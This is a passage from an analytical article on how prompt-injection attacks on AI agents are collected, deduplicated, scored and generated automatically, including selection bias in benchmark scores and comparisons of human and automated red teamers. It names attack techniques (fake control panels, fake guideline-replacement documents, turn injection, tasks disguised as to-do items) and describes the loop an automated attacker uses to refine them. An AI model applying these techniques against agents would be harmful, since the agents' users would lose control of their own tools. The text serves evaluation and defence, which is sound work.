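Judging errors matter most for resistant models. If 1,000 attempts include five real successes and the judge wrongly accepts 0.5% of the failures, about half of the recorded successes are false. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the apparent success rate of repeating harmful requests unchanged depended on the judging method. It was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Reruns catch errors that come from randomness, but not errors the judge makes every time. ART's judge, which accepted "week-end" as French, would probably have done so again on a rerun.

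The tested model was one of several sources of randomness in the Arena. A language model judged the final reply in 34 of the 41 scenarios, and another simulated the tools' output in some. Even so, for Claude and GPT models, at least 50% of the attacks that had broken a model succeeded again when rerun on it, about the same as for less robust models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every string tried on Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to work, reruns would have succeeded about 0.5% of the time, the same as its ASR in the contest. The actual rate was at least a hundred times higher, so chance successes cannot make up most of the collection for Opus 4.5.

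### What transferred in the Arena

Dziemian and colleagues ran the benchmark once on each of the 13 contest models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with reasoning switched off. Their results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same, are rerun rates. The table summarises some rows.

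| Source model | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on weaker ones, but attacks that beat a weak model seldom work on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often use simpler strategies. They may be right, but the matrix would show the same asymmetry if attacks differed only in strength and models only in resistance, since an attack strong enough to beat Opus 4.5 would usually beat the rest.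 Contestants could also adapt a successful strategy from one model to another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated transfer.

The row for Opus 4.5 rests on few attacks. If they are treated as 44 independent trials, the 44% rate has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 59%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the attacks cover few scenarios and some contestants reused their templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites a general warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. The zero for Qwen's attacks is more certain, since no successes in 276 independent trials gives an upper 95% limit of about 1.1%.

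### The effect on the Arena's scores

The team did not exclude source models from the reruns. This kept the test the same for every model, but as a result 13 of the 15 scores include attacks that originally broke the model being scored.

The effect on Opus 4.5's score is proportionally large. Its 2.5% attack success rate corresponds to about 67 successes. The 44 attacks chosen because they broke Opus 4.5 make up only 1.6% of the benchmark, but they succeeded in at least 50% of reruns, so they account for at least 22 of those successes, or about a third. Without them, its score would be at most about 1.7%.

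More of the attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro than from any other model (344), and it scored 45%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 16%, but none of the attacks came from it because it was not in the contest. Dziemian calls the lower score a major improvement in robustness. The selection bias also favours Gemini 3 Pro in this comparison, and could explain some of the 29-point gap.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45% attack success rate is about 1,206 successes. The bias would be largest if all 344 of the attacks that originally broke it had worked again. Removing them would then leave 862 successes out of 2,335, or 37%. If half had worked again, the rate would be 44%. A matched comparison also removes those 344 attacks from Gemini 3 Pro's results, which would raise its rate to about 18% if none of them had worked. Even under these least favourable assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro's rate is about 18 points lower,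 so its advantage on these attacks is real.

That advantage was measured on attacks people wrote for other models. Removing the older model's attacks cannot show what contestants would have found after practising on the newer one for a few weeks. Experiments by Kurakin and colleagues suggest that they would have found attacks that worked, because replayed attacks almost never beat recent Gemini models but a fresh search often did.

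The bias can also make a difference look smaller than it is. Kimi K2 scored 30% with reasoning on and 35% with it off, where lower is better. Only the version with reasoning had been in the contest, so only that version faced attacks chosen for beating it. The true benefit of reasoning for this model is therefore probably larger than five points, although the team ran each attack only once.

Attacks collected from the model being tested matter most when two scores are both close to zero. On the injection benchmark that Schneier discusses, Claude Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 0.5% for a single attempt, and its successor, Opus 5, had 0.2%. If TechFeed's count of 1,130 attacks is right and each counts equally, the difference is three to four attacks. Seven attacks collected from Opus 4.8 that succeeded on half of their reruns would be enough to produce that difference. Schneier's post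 does not list the models that the attacks were collected from, so a reader can't tell whether this happened.

### Evidence from other test sets

The transfer results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* agree with the Arena's on the main points. In ART, attacks succeeded most often against the model they had originally broken. Attacks that had broken robust models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also worked on many other models, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were vulnerable to attacks that had first broken a variety of other models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, the speaker estimates that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

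ART also found that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were vulnerable to each other's attacks, as were GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Selection may therefore favour some new models more than others. A new model may inherit part of its predecessor's disadvantage if many of the selected attacks broke that predecessor, while a new company's first model inherits none.

ART's attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. They succeeded in nearly every scenario within about ten tries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, as they did on most of the other models. This is good evidence that the attacks generalise but a poor test of bias, because success rates close to 100% on every model would hide any difference between the source models and models outside the contest.

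The problem is older than agents. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues took four language-understanding tests and removed the questions that one chosen model found easy, repeating this with 18 models in turn. Models usually fell several places in the ranking on tests filtered with their own base model, and never rose. RoBERTa-Large also scored well below chance on an existing test for which people had been paid to write questions it got wrong. Difficult questions alone would only push a score down towards chance, so a score below chance suggests that choosing questions the model got wrong also lowered its score.

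Filtering also left a higher proportion of questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer, so selecting for a model's failures had also selected for doubtful labels. Similarly, an attack set built from successful attacks will include some that the judge wrongly marked as successful.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, report much less bias. They generated jailbreaks on four small open-weight models, kept those that worked on the most models, and tested the resulting set on models not used to build it. To check for family bias, they rebuilt the set without the Llama models and then without the Gemma models. The scores of four other models from those families fell by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, and at most one changed rank.

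This counter-evidence is useful but has two limits. First, three of the four models scored about 90% or more, which left little room for a fall to show in the rankings, and the fourth fell from 7.0% to 5.6%, a drop of a fifth. Second, the comparison tested relatives of the source models, whereas the Arena's problem is largest for the source models themselves. The results also did not consistently favour newcomers, since 10 of the 13 unseen models had a higher ASR than the average for the four used in construction. Keeping only attacks that beat several models may explain much of this, because it discards those that suit only one.

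### Remedies and their costs

**Leaving out attacks chosen because they broke the target model** is the easiest correction, because it needs no new runs if the custodian has recorded each attack's source. Where models from one developer share weaknesses, it makes sense to leave out attacks chosen against that developer's other models too. This also removes attacks the developer may have received for training.

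Each model is then tested on a slightly different set of attacks. Opus 4.5 would not be tested on its 44 attacks, the strongest in the set, but every other model would. Comparing two models fairly means removing the attacks of both, which leaves 2,291 attacks for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and the pairwise results may not produce a consistent ranking. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer already rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons of ASR. A single leaderboard of scores from different attack sets would add another such comparison.

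**Balancing the sources** stops the weakest models from dominating the set. ART nearly achieved this by limiting the set to five attacks per pair of scenario and model. With 22 source models, each model's own attacks were under 5% of the set, so they could not raise its score by more than about five points. The Arena's counts are much less even, but weighting could correct this afterwards. If each of the 13 sources counted equally, the 2,679 attacks would give about the same precision as 2,000 equally weighted ones, which is a moderate loss.

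However, balancing without excluding the attacks that originally broke each model would increase the bias against the most robust model, Opus 4.5. The attacks that broke it would rise from 1.6% of the weight to 7.7%. If half of them succeeded again when rerun, they alone would add nearly four points to its score, more than its whole score today.

**Collecting from robust models** yields attacks that work on many models. *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on collecting test data with a model in the loop, recommends using the best models available, preferably several with different strengths. In the Arena, however, each success against Opus 4.5 cost around $30 in prizes. A set drawn from one robust model is also badly biased against that model. On the 44 attacks collected from Opus 4.5 alone, Opus 4.5 would have an attack success rate of at least 50%, even though it was the most resistant model in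 the contest, while at least one weaker model would have a rate of 44%.

Zhang and colleagues made a related choice by keeping the attacks that beat several models. This raised the average attack success rate on unseen models to 81.8%, from 53.1% for a random selection. But the set separated only 71.1% of model pairs with confidence, instead of 86.7%, because most of the attacks beat most models. Selecting attacks this way also makes a set less likely to reveal weaknesses that only one model has.

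**Keeping failed attempts** avoids selecting attacks by whether they worked in the contest, and it is the only way of reusing old attacks that could reveal one that failed then but works on a new model. It is expensive because the Arena had about 31 attempts for every success, so a random sample containing 2,679 successes would have about 84,000 strings. Running them once would cost about $4,700 per model at 5.6 cents each, which is what an AgentDojo scenario cost on GPT-4o in 2024.

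A custodian could run a small sample of the failures and weight the results to represent all of them. With 2,679 successes and 2,679 failures, each failure would stand for about 98 attempts and each success for about three, so a few old failures that worked on a new model would largely determine its score. Some attempts the Arena recorded as failures may actually have worked, because contestants left most of their attempts unjudged. People also wrote all of these attacks for older models, so even the complete record would lack the attacks they would have invented for a new one.

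**Collecting new attacks on each new model** removes the advantage a model gets from being tested on attacks chosen because they broke earlier models. The Arena paid an average of about 15 cents in prizes per attempt. At that rate, the 12,000 attempts that Opus 4.5 received would cost about $1,800, not counting staff, scenarios and model calls.

A fair comparison requires equal effort, which equal numbers of attempts do not guarantee. Contestants bring what they learned from attacking earlier models, so later models face better attackers. Running old and new models side by side in every contest would fix this, but it multiplies the cost by the number of models and depends on developers keeping the old ones available.

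## Telling a new attack from a reworded one

Collecting new attacks for each model is worth the money only if they differ from the old ones in ways that affect how the model responds. A custodian can truthfully say that every string in its latest edition is new, even if most are old templates with a new account number.

### Three levels of novelty

An attack can be new as a string, as a wording or as a technique. Suppose developers already know an attack that puts a fake note from Dana at the foot of the newsletter, asking the assistant to leave out the dentist's message. If the attacker changes "dentist" to "bank", only the string is new. If the attacker writes a note that shares no sentence with the old one but still claims to be from Dana, the wording is new too. The technique is new only if the attacker finds another way to get the assistant to obey.

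*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two techniques that an attacker could use for the same goal. One makes the agent's current task look finished, then resets its instructions. The other presents the attacker's goal as ordinary workflow data, such as an item on a to-do list, so that it doesn't look like an order from outside.

Suppose a custodian publishes an edition of 1,000 attack strings, none of which appeared in the previous edition. Of these, 700 are old templates with a new goal filled in, 280 are new wordings of old techniques, and 20 use techniques that the previous edition lacked. The edition is 100% new by string, 30% new by wording and 2% new by technique. An agent that resists every old technique in any wording but has no defence against the other 20 attacks has an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. A reader who believed that all 1,000 attacks used new techniques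 would think the agent nearly immune to new techniques, but it failed against all of them.

One attack template can produce a new string for every scenario with almost no effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a template with a blank for the harmful request, which made agents break their rules in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Whether an attack counts as new also depends on what the custodian can compare it with. The custodian can check the attack against earlier editions of its own test set and public collections, but not against a developer's private training data.

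### Finding identical strings

Exact hashing uses a function to turn each string into a short fingerprint. Identical strings always get the same fingerprint, and different strings almost never share one unless someone engineers a match. Dziemian and colleagues used the hash function MD5 to remove duplicates from the Arena's attempts. They compared strings only within the same model and scenario, so a string that a contestant tried on nine models counted nine times.

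That rule works for counting attempts, because each model is a separate test, but it works less well for a benchmark. The team also sampled the benchmark's attacks by pair of string and source model, so the same string could enter the benchmark several times.

Hashing never merges different attacks, but it misses any copy with a changed space, capital letter or name. A custodian could catch more copies by first converting the text to lower case and replacing names and numbers with placeholders. But this would sometimes merge attacks that behave differently. For example, AgentDojo's "important message" attack lost about half or more of its success when it used the wrong name for the user or the model.

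### Grouping similar strings

To find copies with small changes, both Gray Swan teams used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning:

1. An embedding model converts each attack into a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A program calculates the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
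3. The program links two attacks if their similarity is above a threshold.
4. All attacks that a chain of links connects form one cluster, known as a connected component.

The teams linked attacks differently. The ART team set the threshold at 0.9, looked only at each attack's 100 nearest neighbours, and kept only links between attacks on different scenarios, because it wanted to find templates that work in many settings. If contestants had written hundreds of versions of a template for one scenario, all 100 neighbours of each version might belong to that scenario, and the program would find no links for them. The Arena team set the threshold at 0.8 and reported only clusters that covered at least three scenarios.

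The small difference in threshold can have a large effect because links form chains. If attacks A and C each have a similarity of just over s to attack B, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2s² − 1. That is 0.62 for a threshold of 0.9 but only 0.28 for 0.8, so the Arena's method can put two quite different attacks in one cluster. The table shows the five clusters it found.

| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Average similarity | Contestants |
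|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.920 | 1 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the agent's guidelines | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.829 | 1 |
| Heavily formatted list of high-priority rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Invented ethical "modes" for interpreting rules | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Harmless opening, such as a job application, followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.845 | 9 |

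Four people wrote 98 of the 117 attacks, each writing one cluster. In both the formal document and the formatted list, the attacker claims an authority that overrides the agent's normal rules, so a human reader might well call them one technique. The cluster from nine people may reflect a trick they all knew, or it may exist because job applications resemble one another, whatever the attacker adds at the end.

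Similarity scores for whole strings generally depend too much on subject matter. He et al. point out that details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate these scores. Two attacks that use the same technique can therefore look unrelated because one concerns a payment and the other a calendar, while two different techniques aimed at the same payment can look alike.

Attackers can also exploit measures of variety. RL-Hammer, an automated attack tool, can earn a reward for varied strings, with variety measured by shared wording or embedding distance. According to He and colleagues, it satisfied these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the start, while using the same technique.

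### Sorting attacks by technique

To tell whether two differently worded attacks use the same technique, someone has to read them. Dziemian and colleagues gave most of this work to language models:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tagged each submission with up to eight strategies and described them, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions.
2. An embedding model converted the descriptions to numbers, and a standard method called k-means sorted them into nearly 1,000 groups.
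3. Gemini 3 Flash read ten descriptions from each group and wrote a name and summary.
4. Gemini 3 Pro reduced these to a short list.
5. The team inspected the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies, then assigned them to all the attempts.

Comparing descriptions of attacks instead of the attacks themselves reduces the influence of subject matter, but the procedure tends to lose rare techniques. A group contains about 150 descriptions on average. If two of them describe an unusual technique, a random sample of ten has only a 13% chance of including either. When the sample misses both, the technique is counted as a more common one, even though a custodian looking for new attacks would want to find it.

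The label counts are also hard to interpret. Each attempt received about four labels, so a strategy's success rate partly reflects the other strategies that contestants combined with it. Some contestants used one strategy repeatedly, and the team kept those attempts because it saw no clearly right way to remove them.

*AutoPI* instead uses a published list, PIATLAS, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the goal or entry point. The list has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Because the list is the same for everyone, evaluators can compare attack sets by technique coverage, the share of entries with at least one successful attack. On AgentDojo, *AutoPI*'s fullest search covered more than 90% of the techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, while no other attack method in the comparison covered more than 65%.

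A technique counts as covered after one lucky success, and techniques missing from the fixed list are never counted. Coverage can also miss attacks that are new only in how they combine techniques, since a typical template in existing collections combines three.

Still, the choice of technique can change the result greatly. *AutoPI* cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use turn injection, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used turn injection, but its search had not exhausted that technique.

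### How many independent attacks a set contains

How much precision an ASR loses to repeated templates depends on the within-cluster correlation, which is 0 if versions of a template succeed independently and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For n attacks in clusters of m, with correlation ρ, the effective size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If a set has 1,000 attacks in 100 clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.6 within clusters, the sample size has to be divided by 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The set is then about as informative as 156 independent attacks. If the measured ASR is 5%, treating the attacks as independent gives a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. Accounting for the clusters widens it to about 1.6% to 8.4%.

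| Correlation within clusters | Effective size | 95% interval around a 5% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 0.2 | 357 | ±2.3 points |
| 0.6 | 156 | ±3.4 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±4.3 points |

When clusters differ in size, the largest usually reduce the effective size the most. One template with 100 versions among 900 unrelated attacks gives an effective size of about 144 at the same correlation of 0.6, slightly less than 100 clusters of ten would give. If the Arena's five clusters all belong to its 2,679-attack benchmark and every other attack is independent, a correlation of 0.6 would cut the effective size to about 1,300, although the clusters make up only 4% of the set. The true correlation may be lower, since the 63 versions of the control panel are spread over 21 scenarios. At 0.2, the effective size would be about 2,000.

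Deleting duplicates does not always help. In the set with 100 clusters of ten, keeping one attack from each cluster leaves 100 attacks, fewer than the full set's effective size of 156. In the set with one dominant template, the same rule leaves 901 attacks, which is a large improvement. A custodian could also keep every version and give each cluster equal weight. Outsiders cannot make these corrections because they don't know which attacks belong together or how each one performed.

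### A larger collection that taught less

Developers also train agents on collected attacks, and repetition among those attacks may reduce what an agent learns. He et al. ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. They used 560 pairs from AgentDyn, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

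The team then trained a copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. It tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo pairs with three attacks absent from the training. One attack was fixed, and the other two searched for a working string with about 250 attempts per pair. The worst-case ASR, which is the result of whichever attack did best, was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

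Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* converts these rates to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. The same conversion is useful for all four of the paper's setups, which cover two models and two training methods. The methods are supervised training, in which the model imitates correct actions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outcomes.

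| Model and training method | Hijacked tasks, trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked tasks, trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection did worse in three of the four setups, but only one gap is wider than two tasks. That gap is about 1.9 standard errors if the 40 tasks are independent, and they are not. The team chose pairs that older attacks had already broken on the undefended Qwen3-4B, then sorted them by the attacker's goal before taking ten from each environment. All ten Slack pairs therefore share one goal, and the 40 pairs cover only 17 goals. The experiment shows that a larger collection of attacks need not produce a safer agent, but it is weaker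 evidence that a larger collection produces a less safe one.

He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept reusing a few techniques. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out the details of the task. They then used dictionary learning, a statistical method, to reduce the descriptions to at most 32 recurring elements. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how completely those elements explained attacks from a separate set. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages of collection.

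A collection cannot lose techniques as it grows, so a falling score must come from the measurement method. He and colleagues suggest that repeated techniques crowd out the others when the method builds its list of elements. They have not checked the grader against human judgement, and they do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the difference in attack success rate.

Results from their own attack tool also support their account. The tool earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the existing elements do not explain. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and training on its collections gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four setups. The larger number of attacks therefore did no harm when the attacks were more varied. *AutoPI* cites another experiment consistent with this, in which adding generated attacks that clustered on two templates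 to an agent's training raised the ASR of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### The deduplicated set behind Claude Opus 5's score

TechFeed's counts for the Claude Opus 5 test match Anthropic's system card. Anthropic writes that the benchmark builds on the Arena competition with 28 new scenarios and that, "after deduplicating attacks", it contains 1,130 attacks chosen for high transferability across target models. Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are not directly comparable, because that model took part in the competition that supplied the attacks. This suggests that the other models in the comparison, including Opus 4.8, did not take part. If so, Opus 5 had no advantage over Opus 4.8 from that source.

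The card does not define a duplicate or give the number of attacks before deduplication. If the organisers compared hashes, the 1,130 attacks could include many versions of one template. If they kept one attack from each embedding cluster, the set would be much more varied. Help Net Security advises buyers of security tests to ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered, but the card does not give that figure for this benchmark.

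The set averages about 40 attacks per scenario and the Arena's list has 27 strategies, so some attacks in the same scenario must share a main strategy unless the organisers used finer categories. Choosing attacks that transfer well may add to the repetition, because contestants most often reuse templates that work on many models.

Attacks that share a scenario are not independent even if their techniques differ, because they face the same task, tools, goal and judge. A correlation of 0.1 within each scenario would reduce the effective sample size from 1,130 to about 230. The single-attempt results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by only three to four successful attacks. If those were versions of one template, the newer model may have improved on this measure by resisting that template alone. However, Anthropic's tests with attackers that adapt their strings also found Opus 5 much more resistant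 than Opus 4.8, so these few successes are not the only evidence of improvement.

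## Attacks written by a language model during the test

A saved attack set starts to go out of date as soon as the custodian finishes it, however carefully they remove repeats. An evaluator can instead have an attacker model write the attacks during the test. The largest AI developers now use automated attackers on their own agents, and the results depend heavily on how they build the attacker and how many tries they give it.

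### How the loop works

To test Dana's assistant this way, the evaluator would tell the attacker model its goal, a summary without the dentist's message, and where its text will appear, the foot of the newsletter. The test then runs in rounds:

1. The attacker model writes one or more candidate attack strings.
2. The evaluator's software puts each string in a copy of the newsletter and has the assistant summarise the mail.
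3. The judge checks whether the dentist's message is missing, and a scoring rule estimates how close each failure came.
4. The software keeps the more promising strings and shows them to the attacker model with their results.
5. The attacker model writes new strings, and the rounds continue until one succeeds or the budget runs out.

Nasr and colleagues describe this as a cycle of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating, and note that human red teamers follow the same one.

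Scoring failed attacks is the hard part. The judge answers only yes or no, and the answer is nearly always no when the agent is resistant, so the attacker model gets no information about which attempts came close. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind first asked a language model to grade each response, as some jailbreak tools do, but the grader had difficulty ranking the failures. They then scored each response by how many edits it would take to turn it into the exact tool call the attacker wanted, so a call to the right tool with the wrong contents scored better than an unrelated reply. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the agent's full output as text, along with a score from 1 to 10 from another language model.

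### Prompted, search-based and trained attackers

A prompted attacker is an ordinary language model that receives instructions and, usually, the results of its earlier tries. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change. In Google's actor-critic attack, for example, one model proposes a string, the target returns the probability of the attacker's desired action, and a second model suggests improvements.

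A search-based attacker adds a pool of past attempts, and a rule for choosing among them, to a prompted language model. In the search by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a sample of earlier strings with their scores and wrote eight new ones in each round. The pool was a grid sorted by length and variety, with only one string in each cell, so that a single successful style could not push out all the others. The distinction between search-based and prompted attackers is not sharp. Google's version of a published method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), for example, has a language model write the strings, as a prompted attacker does, but it also searches through branches of them and drops the weak ones.

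Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write strings like those that worked. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five tries each for every test item. They used this attacker on jailbreak defences and simpler injection tests, and used the search attack on AgentDojo. Against one defence, Data Sentinel, the trained attacker's first attempts were simple and failed. Midway through training it found a few partial successes, which it then quickly refined.

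A prompted attacker starts each scenario with only its instructions and examples, while a trained attacker also has what it learned from earlier targets. Readers therefore need to know which targets a trained attacker learned from to interpret its results.

### What stays fixed and what to report

In a generated test, the evaluator fixes the attacker, its budget and the feedback it receives, not the strings. Another team can't expect to reproduce the same attacks. It can hope to reproduce the attack success rate (ASR), within some margin, if the first team reports the following:

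- the attacker model's version, instructions and settings, and any training it had, including the models it practised on
- the attacks or examples it started from
- what it knew about the defence, and what it saw after each try
- the budget, counted in runs of the target model, and whether the attacker could start again after getting stuck
- which scenarios it practised on and which ones produced the score
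- whether the score counts every attempt, scenarios with at least one success, or the results of the best string
- the target's settings and safeguards, and the judge
- the number of complete runs and how much they differed.

What the attacker knows about a defence can change the result. Nasr and colleagues tested their attacker against MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its tool calls. The attacker succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when it knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time when it knew the full design. Against defences that screen incoming text, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to get.

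Testers can easily overlook how many times they run an attack. Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs of their search but ran it only once per scenario. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, automated attacks on Claude Mythos 5 in coding tasks succeeded in 8 of 40 scenarios without extra safeguards and in 11 of 40 with them. The safeguards are unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the difference is probably due to chance.

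Another team can't repeat even a fully reported test if it can't get the attacker model. The reinforcement-learning attacker in Nasr and colleagues' work started from a closed-source model without safety training, and companies eventually withdraw commercial models too. Saved logs help in part, because outsiders can use them to check the judge's decisions and replay the attack strings as a fixed set.

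### How developers use automated attackers

The main published uses differ enough that their success rates are not comparable with one another.

| Test | What the attacker practised on | Budget | What the published rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Conversations separate from the scored ones | 1,560 to 12,519 queries for each successful reported string | Conversations in which the best string worked |
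| Search by Nasr and colleagues | The scored scenario | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Scenarios with at least one success |
| Anthropic, coding | The scored scenarios, with earlier models as targets | 200 attempts per scenario | Attempts, and scenarios with at least one success |
| Anthropic, computer use | The scored scenarios | 200 attempts per scenario | Attempts, and scenarios with at least one success |
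| OpenAI, Atlas browser agent | Simulated runs of the target agent | Not published | No rate published |

Google's test sets the strictest requirement for a single attack string, which has to work without the attacker knowing the conversation or the secret in it. The attacker wants the agent to send out this secret, such as a passport number, by email or through a calendar entry. For each scenario, Shi and colleagues created 2,000 conversations, each with a different invented secret, and divided them into practice, validation and test sets. In each step the attacker tries a string on 25 to 50 practice conversations, so 2,160 queries allow roughly 43 to 86 steps.

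The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks from its automated tools and ran the attackers again. The table shows the ASR of the best string each method found for stealing a passport number. Beam search, the third method, adds random word fragments to a plain request and keeps those that raise the chance of success, so no language model writes its attacks.

| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
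|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate of the new attacks fell from about 89% to 42%. When the team replayed a large set of old strings written for Gemini 2.0, the rate fell further, from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the newer model's robustness without the new attacks. The replay used different tools and more kinds of private data, so the two drops are not exactly comparable.

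Anthropic uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and "human-in-the-loop insights". In coding tasks with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. It broke 23 of the 40 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and 13 for Opus 5. Anthropic also runs probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. With the probes on, Shade broke four scenarios for Opus 5.

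In the coding test, Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios that produce the score, which helps the attacker. But it practised on earlier models before moving to the new ones, so it may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 5. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive towards the attacker, which is a fair description of the scenarios and the number of attempts, but less so of the practice on older models.

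The computer-use test, in which the agent operates a screen, has only 14 scenarios. Shade made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning on and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15, all in one scenario. Opus 5's success rate therefore depends mostly on that scenario. If Shade had succeeded in one more scenario, the per-scenario ASR would have risen from 7% to 14%.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack a browser agent. The model can send draft attacks to a simulator before choosing a final one. The simulator returns a full record of what the agent would have done, including private reasoning that outsiders never see. In OpenAI's example, the model planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief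 executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI says that the attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies absent from the company's human red teaming and from outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent on these attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. The post is good evidence of how OpenAI develops its defences, but it includes no success rates for the attacker, or for the agent before and after training, so readers have little basis for judging how well the defences work.

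### Automated attackers against human red teamers

The best matched comparison is still the one by Nasr and colleagues, in which the crowd broke all 29 combinations and the search broke 69%. Up to several hundred people may have tried each combination, while the search had one run with no restart. If the search failed only by chance, at least one of three independent runs would have succeeded on about 97% of the combinations. If it failed because some scenarios were hard, more runs would have helped much less. Nasr and colleagues expect more runs to help significantly, because their search varied so much between runs.

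The gap is smaller when the search is compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke about two more combinations than the search, and the other two broke fewer. People also put more effort into some challenges than others. On this evidence, in 2025 a crowd was stronger than one automated run, and the automated run was about as good as a dedicated competitor.

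Nasr and colleagues also found that the human crowd was more efficient per query than the automated search, which usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. But a query takes a person minutes and a program seconds, so comparing by number of queries gives people an advantage that shifts to programs when comparing by elapsed time.

Human attackers also did better than automated ones in Anthropic's tests of browser agents, though the comparison is less clean. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, the model's ASR on the company's earlier automated browser test was close to zero. Anthropic then hired professional red teamers, who developed attacks against Opus 4.7. With reasoning on and no safeguards, these succeeded in 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. The new environments were also more complex, which may explain part of the rise.

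In 2026 Gray Swan's founders said that automated attackers now surpass human red teamers. The closest published support is from Kurakin and colleagues, who found that a fresh automated search did better than replayed competition attacks. But the human attacks were old, and contestants who had practised on the same models might have done much better. OpenAI says its attacker found new strategies, which is different from finding more attacks than people do.

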